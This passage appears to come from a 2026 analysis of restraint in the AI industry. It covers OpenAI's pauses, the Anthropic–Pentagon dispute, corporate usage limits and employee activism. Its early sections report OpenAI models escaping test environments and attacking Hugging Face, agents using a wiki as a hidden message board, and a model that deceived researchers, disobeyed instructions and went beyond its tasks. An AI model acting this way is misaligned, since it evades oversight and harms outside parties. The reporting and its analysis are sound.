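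The company's conduct before the hack is harder to defend. On 29 September, The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) reported that two employees had emailed top executives months before the hack because they were worried that OpenAI wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible for the models to come out on time. The two employees, who spoke anonymously, said the company added no security measures in response.

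OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company takes every safety concern seriously and has internal channels for reporting them. He also said it recognised the need to move faster on safety and had slowed some development. His reply appears in a Chinese account of the *Times* investigation, 凤凰网's *OpenAI员工早前警告AI模型失控被无视，模型突破测试环境攻击Hugging Face等机构* (2026). In that account, he doesn't dispute what the emails said.

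OpenAI had already admitted some of this in a technical report. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the report found that the company had missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of test environments. The problem may be much older, since Reuters' *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026) found that some staff had raised security concerns before ChatGPT came out in 2022.

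The two employees were worried about monitoring during tests, which OpenAI expanded in August. Before the hack, the company had apparently put meeting a release date ahead of doing this. Afterwards, it accepted a two-week pause and a 20 per cent overhead. Better monitoring might not have prevented the hack, but OpenAI says later tests suggest that the safeguards already in its public products, which were stronger than those in its own experiments, would have.

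The framework allowed that gap because, at the High level, it requires safeguards against a misbehaving model only for "large-scale internal deployment", and a test isn't obviously a deployment. Any employee may report a possible violation, which OpenAI says it will investigate, but an employee who points out a risk that the rules don't cover has less support in the framework.

Marcus, a long-standing critic of the industry, wanted OpenAI's management replaced (*OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, 2026). Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, told the *Times* that the company's security seemed very poor, but added that other AI companies weren't much better.

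Outsiders also depend heavily on OpenAI's account, and the company has left things out before. In early September, news emerged that its agents had used a German programming wiki as a private message board for roughly two months, which OpenAI hadn't disclosed. According to Fortune (2026), the New York legislator Alex Bores asked whether this proved the need for mandatory rules.

### The second pause and the unfinished framework

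OpenAI restarted its largest run once it believed the new security rules were in place. Just over three weeks later, on 20 September, an agent in a test got round the network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and reviewers received it three minutes later. This was much faster than before July, when OpenAI had missed warning signs for weeks. But a later review found earlier cases of unauthorised internet access that nobody had noticed.

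On 25 September OpenAI again paused training of its latest models, and stopped tests and other work in which the models used tools. ChatGPT and its other public services kept running. The company said it would abandon the training run in which the escape had happened and start a new one. It would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", and it expected to pause again. Condon notes that the announcement came hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal government websites over the summer, so embarrassment may have played a part this time too. The government wasn't asking OpenAI to stop, and Trump told reporters around the same time that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

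Three days later OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. According to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), the company had planned to launch the model in October and expected it to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help. In tests, the model disobeyed instructions, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI said it cancelled the release because researchers had raised safety concerns. Its executives had reportedly set aside similar warnings months before. The cancellation was probably a bigger commercial sacrifice than the August pause. It also had less to do with the framework's thresholds, which measure what a model can do and not how well it behaves.

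OpenAI announced on 18 August that it was rewriting the framework, but gave no completion date. Astra reached the Critical level before the rewrite, contrary to what the company had expected in 2025, and OpenAI judged it by the old definition. The rewrite could set out what safeguards a Critical model needs, which the 2025 version did not specify. It could also weaken or remove the promise to halt.

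Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in an essay that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*). He hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had shared safety standards, and he wanted outside auditors, government agencies and international bodies to enforce frameworks like this one. But he also argued that the best reason to keep training much smarter models quickly was to build defences against dangerous AI, which gives a company that accepts the argument a safety reason to end each pause as soon as it can.

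## Can a developer refuse a powerful customer?

A usage restriction is a developer's rule against using its model for certain purposes. Unlike the slowdowns at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026, which limited the developers' own work, it limits what customers can do, and a powerful customer might not accept it. Anthropic refused to let the US military use its model Claude for two purposes, and the Pentagon responded by labelling the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic kept its restrictions but lost its place as a military supplier, and it was still fighting the label in court in November 2026.

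### The two uses Anthropic ruled out

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Judge Rita Lin sets out the history in the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, signed a two-year agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. Military users had a version called Claude Gov, with looser rules than the public one. They could use it for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations.

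Two prohibitions remained, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. A lethal autonomous weapon would pick out a target, decide that it met the criteria for attack and fire, all without a person. Amodei told the Pentagon that Claude wasn't reliable enough for that, given the harm a mistake could do. He also argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. For example, an agency might lawfully buy many separate sets of records and use AI to combine them into a profile of each person in them.

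Both limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic couldn't see what the military asked Claude Gov to do, and it couldn't change the model or shut it down once the military had installed it.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most but kept these two. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every AI contract. He met Amodei on 24 February, the day Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause, and gave him three days to accept the clause. Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk and cut it off, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions.

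Amodei refused on 26 February, saying Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. He had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. On 3 March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws.

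### The government's case

The Pentagon argued that a supplier shouldn't decide which lawful military operations go ahead. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over them. This is a serious argument even for people who support the two limits, because voters can remove a president but not the head of a company. Anthropic replied that it left military decisions to the military and had never objected to a particular operation. It was refusing to sell its product for two uses, one of which it thought the product couldn't handle safely.

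Officials also doubted that Claude would work when they needed it. The majority in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) accepted this concern. Restrictions that Anthropic trains into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing tasks for government users. There had also been a dispute over whether the contract allowed the military to use Claude in an operation abroad. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), media reports in the court record identified the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January.

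Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, said the company's leaders had once suggested that officials call them in real time to ask for an exception to a limit. A commander in the middle of an operation would have good reason to prefer a supplier that didn't expect such a call.

The government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, told the appeals court in May that the main issue was trust, and that there was a "very real prospect of new red lines", as Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reported. Anthropic's lawyer answered that if Claude didn't meet the government's needs, the government could choose not to buy it, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). But contractors had built Claude into products they sold to the Pentagon, so ending Anthropic's own contract would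 not have removed it from those products. The appeals court thought Hegseth could make a "clean break" instead of examining what every contractor did with Claude.

Some of the evidence was weaker than it first appeared. The best-documented refusals were at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude. Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. Amodei had told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to the operation abroad. Michael at first warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during a battle, but the government stopped relying on that claim after Anthropic gave evidence that it lacked the access to do so. The government then argued that Anthropic might tamper with a future version. Lin replied that many suppliers could do the same, and that the Pentagon tests each new model and decides when to install it.

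### Why two courts disagreed

Anthropic had to sue in two courts because Hegseth had used two laws.

| | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | 27 August 2026, one judge | 25 September 2026, two judges to one |
| Whom the law covers | An "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Is an openly stated limit a supply-chain risk? | No, the law concerns covert acts | It can be, whatever the motive |
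| Why the government acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Result | Designation struck down | Designation upheld |

Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, in violation of the First Amendment. Hegseth had publicly accused the company of "arrogance", and Michael wrote in his memo justifying the designation that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was "increasingly hostile" in the press. The government had recorded no supply-chain concern before the dispute became public. The day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here", which casts doubt on whether officials believed the company might sabotage their weapons.

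Lin also struck down the wider measures. The government conceded that no law allowed Hegseth to bar contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic. However, Lin left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude.

The appeals court considered only the designation under the other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but held that the definition of a supply-chain risk "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic had no remote switch, but it shaped Claude's behaviour every time it trained a new version, and the Pentagon couldn't keep using old versions for ever.

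The two decisions conflict less than their results suggest. The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law she applied. The findings about motive are harder to reconcile, although Lin was also judging the presidential ban and the contractor boycott, the most openly punitive measures. On the evidence, the Pentagon had legitimate reasons to change supplier, but those reasons don't explain why it tried to cut Anthropic off from companies doing unrelated work.

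Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought that "manipulate", listed beside "sabotage", meant deliberate and deceptive acts, not a restriction that a company enforces openly. CCIA, a trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, warns in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling could give the government a way to coerce its suppliers. Henderson feared the same for Anthropic's replacement, which would also have to accept the Pentagon's terms or risk the label.

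On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Anthropic argues in its petition that the ruling gives the government "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Seventeen former officials from both parties backed the request, according to Vincent's *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision* (2026).

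Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to hear Anthropic's case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. That is a small sample, and full appeals courts rarely rehear cases. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in November, so the designation remained in force.

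### What the refusal cost Anthropic

Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cost it between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related clients, and several billion dollars in 2026. More than a hundred business customers contacted the company, worried about being associated with it. One partner, with a contract worth millions of dollars a year, switched to a rival's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. The Treasury, the State Department and other agencies began removing Claude within days.

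Lin halted most of this with a preliminary order on 26 March. The administration then cleared the way for government employees and contractors to keep using Claude, according to PBS's *Appeals court decides against Anthropic in latest round of its AI battle*. But on 8 April the appeals court refused to suspend the other designation, which kept Anthropic out of Pentagon contracts. It described the company's likely loss as a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" and gave more weight to the danger of judges managing military technology during a war.

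Anthropic's business kept growing. The government cited reports from April and June that the company's revenue was rising as evidence that the label had not harmed its reputation. Lin gave the reports little weight because her order was already protecting the company by then. The growth suggests that Anthropic could afford to lose an agreement worth at most $100 million a year on average, but it doesn't show that the company could have survived a boycott by every military contractor. It is unclear how much of the growth, if any, came from customers who admired the refusal.

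The refusal won Anthropic some unusual allies. Retired military officers, 149 former judges, Catholic theologians, civil liberties groups and some employees of OpenAI and Google supported it in the appeals court, where only one outside brief supported the government. A company is also freer to refuse the government when it has a model that officials want, and officials remained interested in Anthropic's technology. In April the White House discussed working with the company on Mythos, its new model for cybersecurity, and news reports said the National Security Agency had begun using it.

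### Which rivals took the work

OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the ban on Anthropic. It published its own account of the terms, which listed mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons among the company's red lines. But the contract allowed "all lawful purposes" and barred OpenAI's models from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy required human control. After criticism, OpenAI added wording against intentional domestic surveillance of Americans.

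OpenAI's limits covered the same subjects as Anthropic's but depended much more on existing rules, whereas Anthropic wanted to forbid some uses even if they were lawful. In an internal memo that later leaked, Amodei called the safety measures in OpenAI's deal "safety theater".

OpenAI said it would also run its models on its own cloud, keep control of their safety features and involve its own security-cleared staff. If that is accurate, OpenAI had more technical control over military use than Anthropic had over Claude Gov. That makes it hard to believe that the Pentagon objected mainly to a supplier having technical control. The government could answer that it trusted OpenAI, which had accepted the government's clause.

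By June the Pentagon was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI to replace Claude on classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). Hegseth's January order requires the "any lawful use" clause in every new AI contract, so those companies could keep a limit only if it was compatible with that clause.

Replacing Claude took longer than planned. In March the Pentagon ordered its removal within 180 days, by early September. On 11 September the Pentagon was still preparing to move the last classified work off Anthropic by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Anthropic's refusal delayed the Pentagon and kept Claude out of two uses, but it couldn't stop the Pentagon from seeking another model for them.

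### Google's promise not to build weapons

Google had made a broader promise eight years earlier. In June 2018, after employees protested against a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage, it published AI principles. It said it would not build AI for weapons whose main purpose was to injure people, or for surveillance that violated international norms. It said it would still work with the military in areas such as cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue.

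The promise had some effect. Google let the drone contract expire, and in October 2018 it dropped out of the competition for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion. It said it couldn't be sure the work would fit its principles, though it also lacked some government certifications the contract required. Microsoft won the contract, which the Pentagon later cancelled.

On 4 February 2025 Google removed from its AI principles the list of things it would not build. In a blog post explaining the change, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, wrote that there was a global competition for leadership in AI, that democracies should lead in AI, and that companies and governments should work together to support national security. In the new principles, Google promises human oversight and respect for international law and human rights, but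 no longer rules out weapons.

Their argument resembles Anthropic's reason for withdrawing its promise to pause, since both companies feared what less careful rivals might do if they held back. Google also had a commercial interest. In July 2025 it received a Pentagon agreement with the same $200 million ceiling as Anthropic's. The timing doesn't prove that Google changed its principles to win the work. The old principles had already allowed much military business, but after the change Google no longer had to explain why a particular contract was acceptable.

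### Limits on police use of facial recognition

IBM, Amazon and Microsoft each limited facial recognition within four days of each other in June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd. Researchers had found that some systems made more mistakes on darker-skinned faces, and a false match could lead to a wrongful arrest.

| Company | Limit announced in June 2020 | Latest known position |
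|---|---|---|
| IBM | Stop selling general-purpose facial recognition | Kept out of that market, but in 2023 won a British government contract that includes matching faces for police and immigration services |
| Amazon | Bar police from using its system, Rekognition, for a year | Extended the ban indefinitely in 2021; its terms forbid police to compare faces in criminal investigations, except to find missing people |
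| Microsoft | Not sell the technology to US police until a national law governs it | Kept the ban and, in 2024, extended it to facial recognition through its Azure OpenAI service |

IBM said its British contract was consistent with its promise because the system couldn't pick out faces in a crowd and wasn't for mass surveillance. That fits the wording of the 2020 promise, which covered "general purpose" software. But someone who had heard only that IBM was leaving facial recognition might be surprised to learn that the contract involved matching suspects' photographs for the police.

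Amazon's and Microsoft's limits are the clearest examples here of restraint that lasted. Amazon's was due to end after a year, and the company could have let it expire without breaking its word. Microsoft tied its limit to a law, which Congress had still not passed when the company widened the ban in 2024.

These limits also cost the two companies fairly little money. Microsoft said in 2020 that it wasn't selling facial recognition to US police, and few police departments were known to use Amazon's. Specialist companies such as Clearview AI and NEC continued to supply the police. The bans probably prevented much less police use than the announcements suggested.

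### Why some limits lasted

Amazon's and Microsoft's limits on facial recognition affected thousands of police departments, none of which could do either company much harm. Anthropic faced a single customer that could influence every defence contractor and invoke national security law. Google dropped its promise without any public ultimatum. Customer pressure therefore doesn't explain every abandoned limit, and a company may also give one up because it wants the business.

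Customers in all three cases could turn to rival suppliers, which made it easier for them to accept a refusal but also meant that the refusal did little to prevent the use the developer objected to. Hegseth told Amodei that the Pentagon had "many other vendors to choose from". He should therefore have had no need to punish Amodei's company, which strengthens the suspicion that he wanted to deter other companies from refusing.

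Where a developer wrote its limits also mattered. Google could remove a published principle without asking anyone. Amazon and Microsoft can also rewrite their limits, but they put them in customers' terms, so a police department that ignores them is breaking an agreement. The Pentagon couldn't remove Anthropic's limits from the existing contract without the company's consent. But a contract doesn't oblige the developer to insist on the same terms next time. Anthropic could have dropped its limits on 27 February, and they survived because its leaders were willing to lose the customer.

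Under the September appeals ruling, a limit that a developer can enforce may help the government label the company a security risk. A vague principle on a website is much less risky, because it gives the Pentagon little reason to fear that the product won't follow its instructions.

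## Can employees restrain their company from inside?

Employees can sometimes restrain their company, but in AI their record is mixed. Google gave up a military drone contract in 2018 after thousands of its staff objected. In April 2026 it signed a much broader agreement with the Pentagon, although hundreds of employees had asked it not to.

### Where employees' power comes from

A frontier developer depends on a fairly small number of people who know how to build its models. If they leave, a rival may hire them, and the developer has to find and train replacements. Steinhorn (2026) writes in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* that Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, worries so much about departures that it hasn't laid anyone off for years.

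Some employees have far more power to restrain their company than others. Alex Turner, a research scientist who campaigned inside DeepMind in early 2026 and then left, writes in *Why I Left Google DeepMind* (2026) that Google wouldn't care if 100 ordinary research engineers quit, but might listen to a few people it couldn't easily replace. Suppose a company would lose $1 million if an ordinary engineer left and $300 million if its chief scientist did, and that one in ten people who threaten to leave actually does. Threats from 100 engineers then have an expected cost of $10 million (100 × 0.1 × $1 million), while a threat from the chief scientist has an expected cost of $30 million. Neither would outweigh a $250 million contract. But if executives were sure the chief scientist would leave, the expected cost would be the full $300 million, so a lot depends on whether they believe the threat.

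Employees can also embarrass a company in public. Reporters listen to them because they know what happens inside, and bad publicity makes recruiting harder. One person who resigned over the drone contract said they could no longer "in good faith recommend anyone join Google", according to Wccftech's *Google Goes Through First Known Mass Resignations*.

AI itself may weaken employees' position. In June 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the company's internal code, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Union supporters at DeepMind told Steinhorn that they want to organise now, before companies can claim that AI could replace researchers too.

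### What staff can do without resigning

The simplest step is to decline an assignment. In 2018 a group of engineers in Google's cloud division refused to build an air gap, a security feature that would have helped the company win sensitive military contracts, and Google postponed it. Those engineers were influential, and someone with more common skills would take a bigger risk, because most American employers can dismiss a worker who refuses a lawful task.

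Employees can also report a concern internally, which is quick and doesn't expose confidential information. But this works only if managers act, and OpenAI's executives reportedly set aside security warnings months before the Hugging Face hack. Staff who then want to go public may have signed away the right to do so. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* reports that in 2024, 11 current and former OpenAI employees and two from DeepMind wrote that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns about risks.

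A petition shows managers how many people share a concern, and an open letter shows everyone else as well. Both take little effort to sign, so executives may doubt how strongly the signatories feel. Signing by name is more convincing because it exposes people to retaliation. American labour law protects employees who act together over pay and working conditions, but it's much less clear that it protects a protest about which customers the company serves.

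Employees who own shares in a listed company can put a proposal to a shareholders' vote. Amazon staff did this in 2019 with a proposal asking for a plan to deal with climate change. Shareholders rejected it, but Amazon announced a climate plan that September, the day before employees were due to walk out. At Google's parent company, Alphabet, such a proposal has almost no chance of passing without the support of Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, who control most of the votes.

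A union can do more than any of these, because it can negotiate a binding agreement and call a strike. Few technology workers belong to one. Steinhorn cites official US figures for union membership of 3.7 per cent in computer and mathematical jobs, compared with 10 per cent in other industries.

### Project Maven

Project Maven was a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse video from the military's fleet of 1,100 drones. In September 2017, Google won a contract to work on it. The Intercept (2018) reported that Google tried to conceal its role by working through another contractor, ECS Federal. Executives played the deal down as worth only $9 million, but the company expected the work to grow to $250 million a year.

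Soon after the news came out in March 2018, more than 3,100 employees had signed a letter to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. The total later passed 4,000, nearly 5 per cent of Alphabet's workforce at the time. They wrote that Google "should not be in the business of war". In demands quoted by The Washington Times (2018), they called on Google to cancel the project, and to publish and enforce a policy that neither it nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology.

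Google described the work as "non-offensive" and said most people had signed before it had a chance to explain, according to a press report republished by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre as *'The business of war'*. In April Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told staff she was sorry the company had signed the contract without ethical guidelines. She promised that Google would take on no similar work until it had them, Fortune (2018) reported. The protest continued. About a dozen employees resigned, and more than 1,000 academics signed their own petition, according to Castelino (2018), in *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons*.

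On 1 June Greene announced that Google would not renew the contract and conceded that the backlash had driven the decision. Six days later Google published its AI principles, in which it promised not to build weapons. It dropped that promise in 2025.

Staff got roughly half of what they asked for. Google let the contract run until March 2019 instead of cancelling it, and its new policy still allowed other military work. When Greene made her announcement, her division was also pursuing a much larger Pentagon cloud contract, according to Fortune's *Google Won’t Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018). The protest affected that bid too. Google withdrew from the competition in October 2018, partly because of the new principles.

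### The 2024 dismissals and what had changed

In April 2024 Google reacted very differently to another protest. Employees occupied offices in New York and California to demand that it abandon Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract under which Google and Amazon provide cloud computing to the Israeli government. Police arrested nine people, and Google dismissed 28 employees the next day. It kept the contract and, according to the organisers, dismissed about 50 employees in all.

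Google said that everyone it dismissed had been involved in disrupting work, while the organisers said that some had taken no part in the sit-ins. Google also said that the contract wasn't for sensitive military work involving weapons or intelligence. The dismissals don't prove that Google would punish someone for signing a petition, which is less disruptive than occupying an office, but they gave anyone thinking of speaking up a good reason to worry.

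Laura Nolan, who resigned from Google over Maven, told the reporter Beatrice Nolan that layoffs across the industry had made staff easier to intimidate (*Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, 2026). She also said that after Maven, Google had closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which made organising harder.

Staff can still organise in large numbers. In July 2026 union leaders delivered a petition for layoff protections that 4,500 employees had signed, more than had signed the Maven letter, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *4,500 Google employees sign petition demanding layoff protections* (2026). The signatories were a smaller share of Alphabet's workforce, which had more than doubled since 2018. The petition suggests that fear for their jobs was a bigger problem for staff than the loss of a mailing list.

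### The letters about the Pentagon in 2026

In February 2026, the Pentagon was pressing Anthropic to drop its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons while also negotiating with Google and OpenAI. Employees of Google and OpenAI published an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", asking their leaders to "stand together" and keep refusing to let the Pentagon use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing people without human oversight. Staff could sign by name or anonymously. The letter had more than 200 signatures on 27 February, according to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026), and later more than 450, almost 400 of them from Google, according to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*. Fortune (2026) reported nearly 900 by 10 March.

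The organisers thought the Pentagon was trying to make each company fear that the other would give in. They wrote that this strategy "only works if none of us know where the others stand" (quoted in Reece, 2026). Their reasoning is sound if the companies face a trust dilemma, in which each will hold back if it expects the other to. But the signatories couldn't commit their employers to anything, and OpenAI made its Pentagon deal while people were still signing. Sam Altman later apologised for a "sloppy and opportunistic" deal. Criticism from staff and customers improved the terms but didn't stop the deal.

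Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s Feud With Pentagon Mushrooms Into Broader Battle* (2026) reported that unions and other groups representing workers at Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft made a similar appeal. By May all three companies had accepted the Pentagon's "any lawful purpose" terms.

Google held out for two months before making its own deal with the Pentagon. In February more than 100 of its AI staff wrote to Jeff Dean, its chief scientist, asking for the same limits as Anthropic's, according to The Decoder's *Google DeepMind and OpenAI employees demand Anthropic-style red lines*. Turner, who organised the letter, puts the final number of signatories at about 250. Turner was relying on Dean because Dean had pledged in 2018 never to support lethal autonomous weapons, and because Google badly needed to keep him. In March Dean joined other Google and OpenAI employees in signing a court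 brief that supported Anthropic, but Turner saw no sign that Dean had threatened to leave over Google's deal. Dean left in August but did not publicly connect his departure to the Pentagon.

Turner also wrote a 25-page proposal for contract limits and an internal review body. Hassabis told Turner to have two senior policy staff evaluate it, but they never gave an assessment.

The campaign did make the Pentagon more hesitant. A *New York Times* report that Turner quotes found that, eight years after the Maven protest, some officials were still reluctant to rely on Google because it had dropped the project. The court brief added to their worry that the company might back out again.

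In April more than 600 staff at DeepMind and Google Cloud asked Pichai to refuse any classified work, and about 20 directors and vice presidents signed the request openly, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*. The signatories argued that Google could not otherwise be certain of avoiding harmful uses.

Google signed the Pentagon contract despite the letter. The contract says Google's AI "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but experts told Beatrice Nolan that this wording doesn't bind the Pentagon. Google must also adjust its safety filters if they block something lawful that the government wants to do. Google told staff in a memo that it "proudly" works with the military. The letter eventually reached about 1,000 signatures, but one DeepMind researcher said many colleagues still didn't know about the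 deal because Google had never clearly told them.

Google stopped bidding for one military drone contract. Even Turner, who is very critical of the company, takes this as evidence that its ethics reviews sometimes affect its decisions.

### The union campaign at DeepMind

In May 2026 DeepMind staff in Britain began campaigning for what would be the first union at a frontier AI laboratory, according to Beatrice Nolan's *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (2026). They want Google to stop the US and Israeli militaries from using its AI, restore its promise not to build weapons and create an independent ethics body. The Next Web reported that they also want each researcher to have the right to refuse a project on moral grounds.

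DeepMind agreed to talks at Acas, Britain's conciliation service, according to AInauten's *Google DeepMind in talks with UK unions*. The talks produced no agreement, and a union official complained that management had treated them as a "box-ticking exercise". The company says it has acted in good faith throughout. On 12 November two unions asked the government's Central Arbitration Committee to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026). Google would have to respect the result. The union would represent about 1,000 people, or 1,200 by Steinhorn's count.

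One of the campaigners, the engineer Sofia Liguori, resigned over the military contracts before the vote (Biddle, *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*). Those who stayed have gained some help from the law, which recently gave unions in Britain a right to enter workplaces. Google has agreed to let another union, Prospect, recruit in its UK offices, according to Stan's *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters* (2026).

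Winning the ballot might not give staff a say over military work. DeepMind argues that staff can negotiate only over matters such as hours and holiday pay. British law largely supports this, because compulsory recognition covers only pay, hours and holidays unless the employer agrees to discuss more. A strike would be a stronger threat because researchers are hard to replace, but the law protects a strike only if it concerns the strikers' own employment. A demand for the right to refuse certain projects fits that requirement much better than a demand that Google drop a customer.

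### "Pacing the Frontier"

A week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face hack, employees across the industry jointly appealed to the US government in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The statement appeared on 28 July with 1,134 signatures, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026), and had 1,324 by 2 August (Willison, 2026). The signatories worked at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and several smaller companies, and the statement's website lists their names and employers.

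Beatrice Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) describes workers who wanted the government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Their reason was the collective action problem. They wanted the means to slow development if it became necessary, but weren't asking for an immediate slowdown.

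Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI signed the open letter, and OpenAI issued a statement supporting it, which Mowshowitz quotes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. This was hardly a case of employees restraining their bosses. The request required no immediate sacrifice from the companies, so its thousand signatures are weaker evidence of staff power than a few hundred on a letter opposing a contract that management wanted.

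The statement may have made it easier for OpenAI to pause in August and for four chief executives to support a slowdown in September, but the hacks are at least as good an explanation. The White House accord that month didn't include the tools the employees had asked for.

### When collective action works

Nearly 5 per cent of Alphabet's staff signed the protest against Maven in 2018, while well under 1 per cent signed the letter of April 2026. Even a handful of engineers were enough to delay the air gap, but they were the people Google needed to build it.

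The Maven protesters also had better timing. Staff learned of Maven six months after Google had signed the contract, but it was due to end in March 2019, so Google could let it lapse without breaching it. In 2026, several hundred people joined the letter to Pichai only after Google had signed the deal.

A specific demand helps because everyone can see whether the company has met it. In late 2025 more than 1,000 Amazon employees warned that the company's AI would do "staggering damage to democracy, our jobs, and the earth" (Paoli, 2025, *More than 1,000 Amazon employees sign open letter*). No single decision could have answered such a broad complaint. But Google rejected the demand to refuse classified work even though it was as clear as the demand to cancel Maven.

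Engineers in 2018 could leave more easily and feared layoffs less, which probably explains part of the difference. Agreeing to employees' demands had also become riskier for the company. Google could drop Maven without the Pentagon punishing it, but by April 2026 the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk for refusing similar terms, and rivals had already accepted them. There are too few cases to say which of these mattered most.

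### Should employees have this much influence?

A common objection is that voters choose the government and shareholders own the company, so staff shouldn't decide military policy for either. Altman made a similar argument in March, when he criticised companies for abandoning democratic norms because they disliked who was in power, as Fortune reported. Staff who sign protest letters may not speak for their colleagues, since most people at Google signed none of these letters and some presumably support military work.

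Employees can reply that they aren't stopping the government from doing anything. It can hire other people, buy from another company or pass a law, but it isn't entitled to a particular researcher's work. Turner adds that Google could help democracies defend themselves, for example with missile defence, while refusing to supply autonomous weapons. As for the owners, Google recruited people while publicly promising not to build weapons, so staff who objected in 2026 were partly asking it to keep that promise.

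This reply works well for a person who refuses to take part, but less well for a few star employees who could force a company to change course by threatening to leave. Their power comes from being hard to replace, and nobody elected them either. A right to refuse individual projects would largely avoid the problem, because a researcher could stay out of weapons work without deciding whether Google does it.

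## What does it cost an employee to resign or speak out?

An employee who resigns from a frontier developer in protest gives up a salary and often shares worth several times as much, while one who speaks out and stays risks dismissal. The loss depends on when they leave, what agreements they have signed and where they go next.

### The costs

Money is usually the biggest loss. Developers pay their staff partly in shares that vest (become the employee's own) over several years. Normally, an employee who leaves keeps the vested shares and loses the rest. In December 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI's stock-based pay averaged about $1.5 million per employee that year. Frontier developers also commonly advertise engineering salaries of $300,000 or more.

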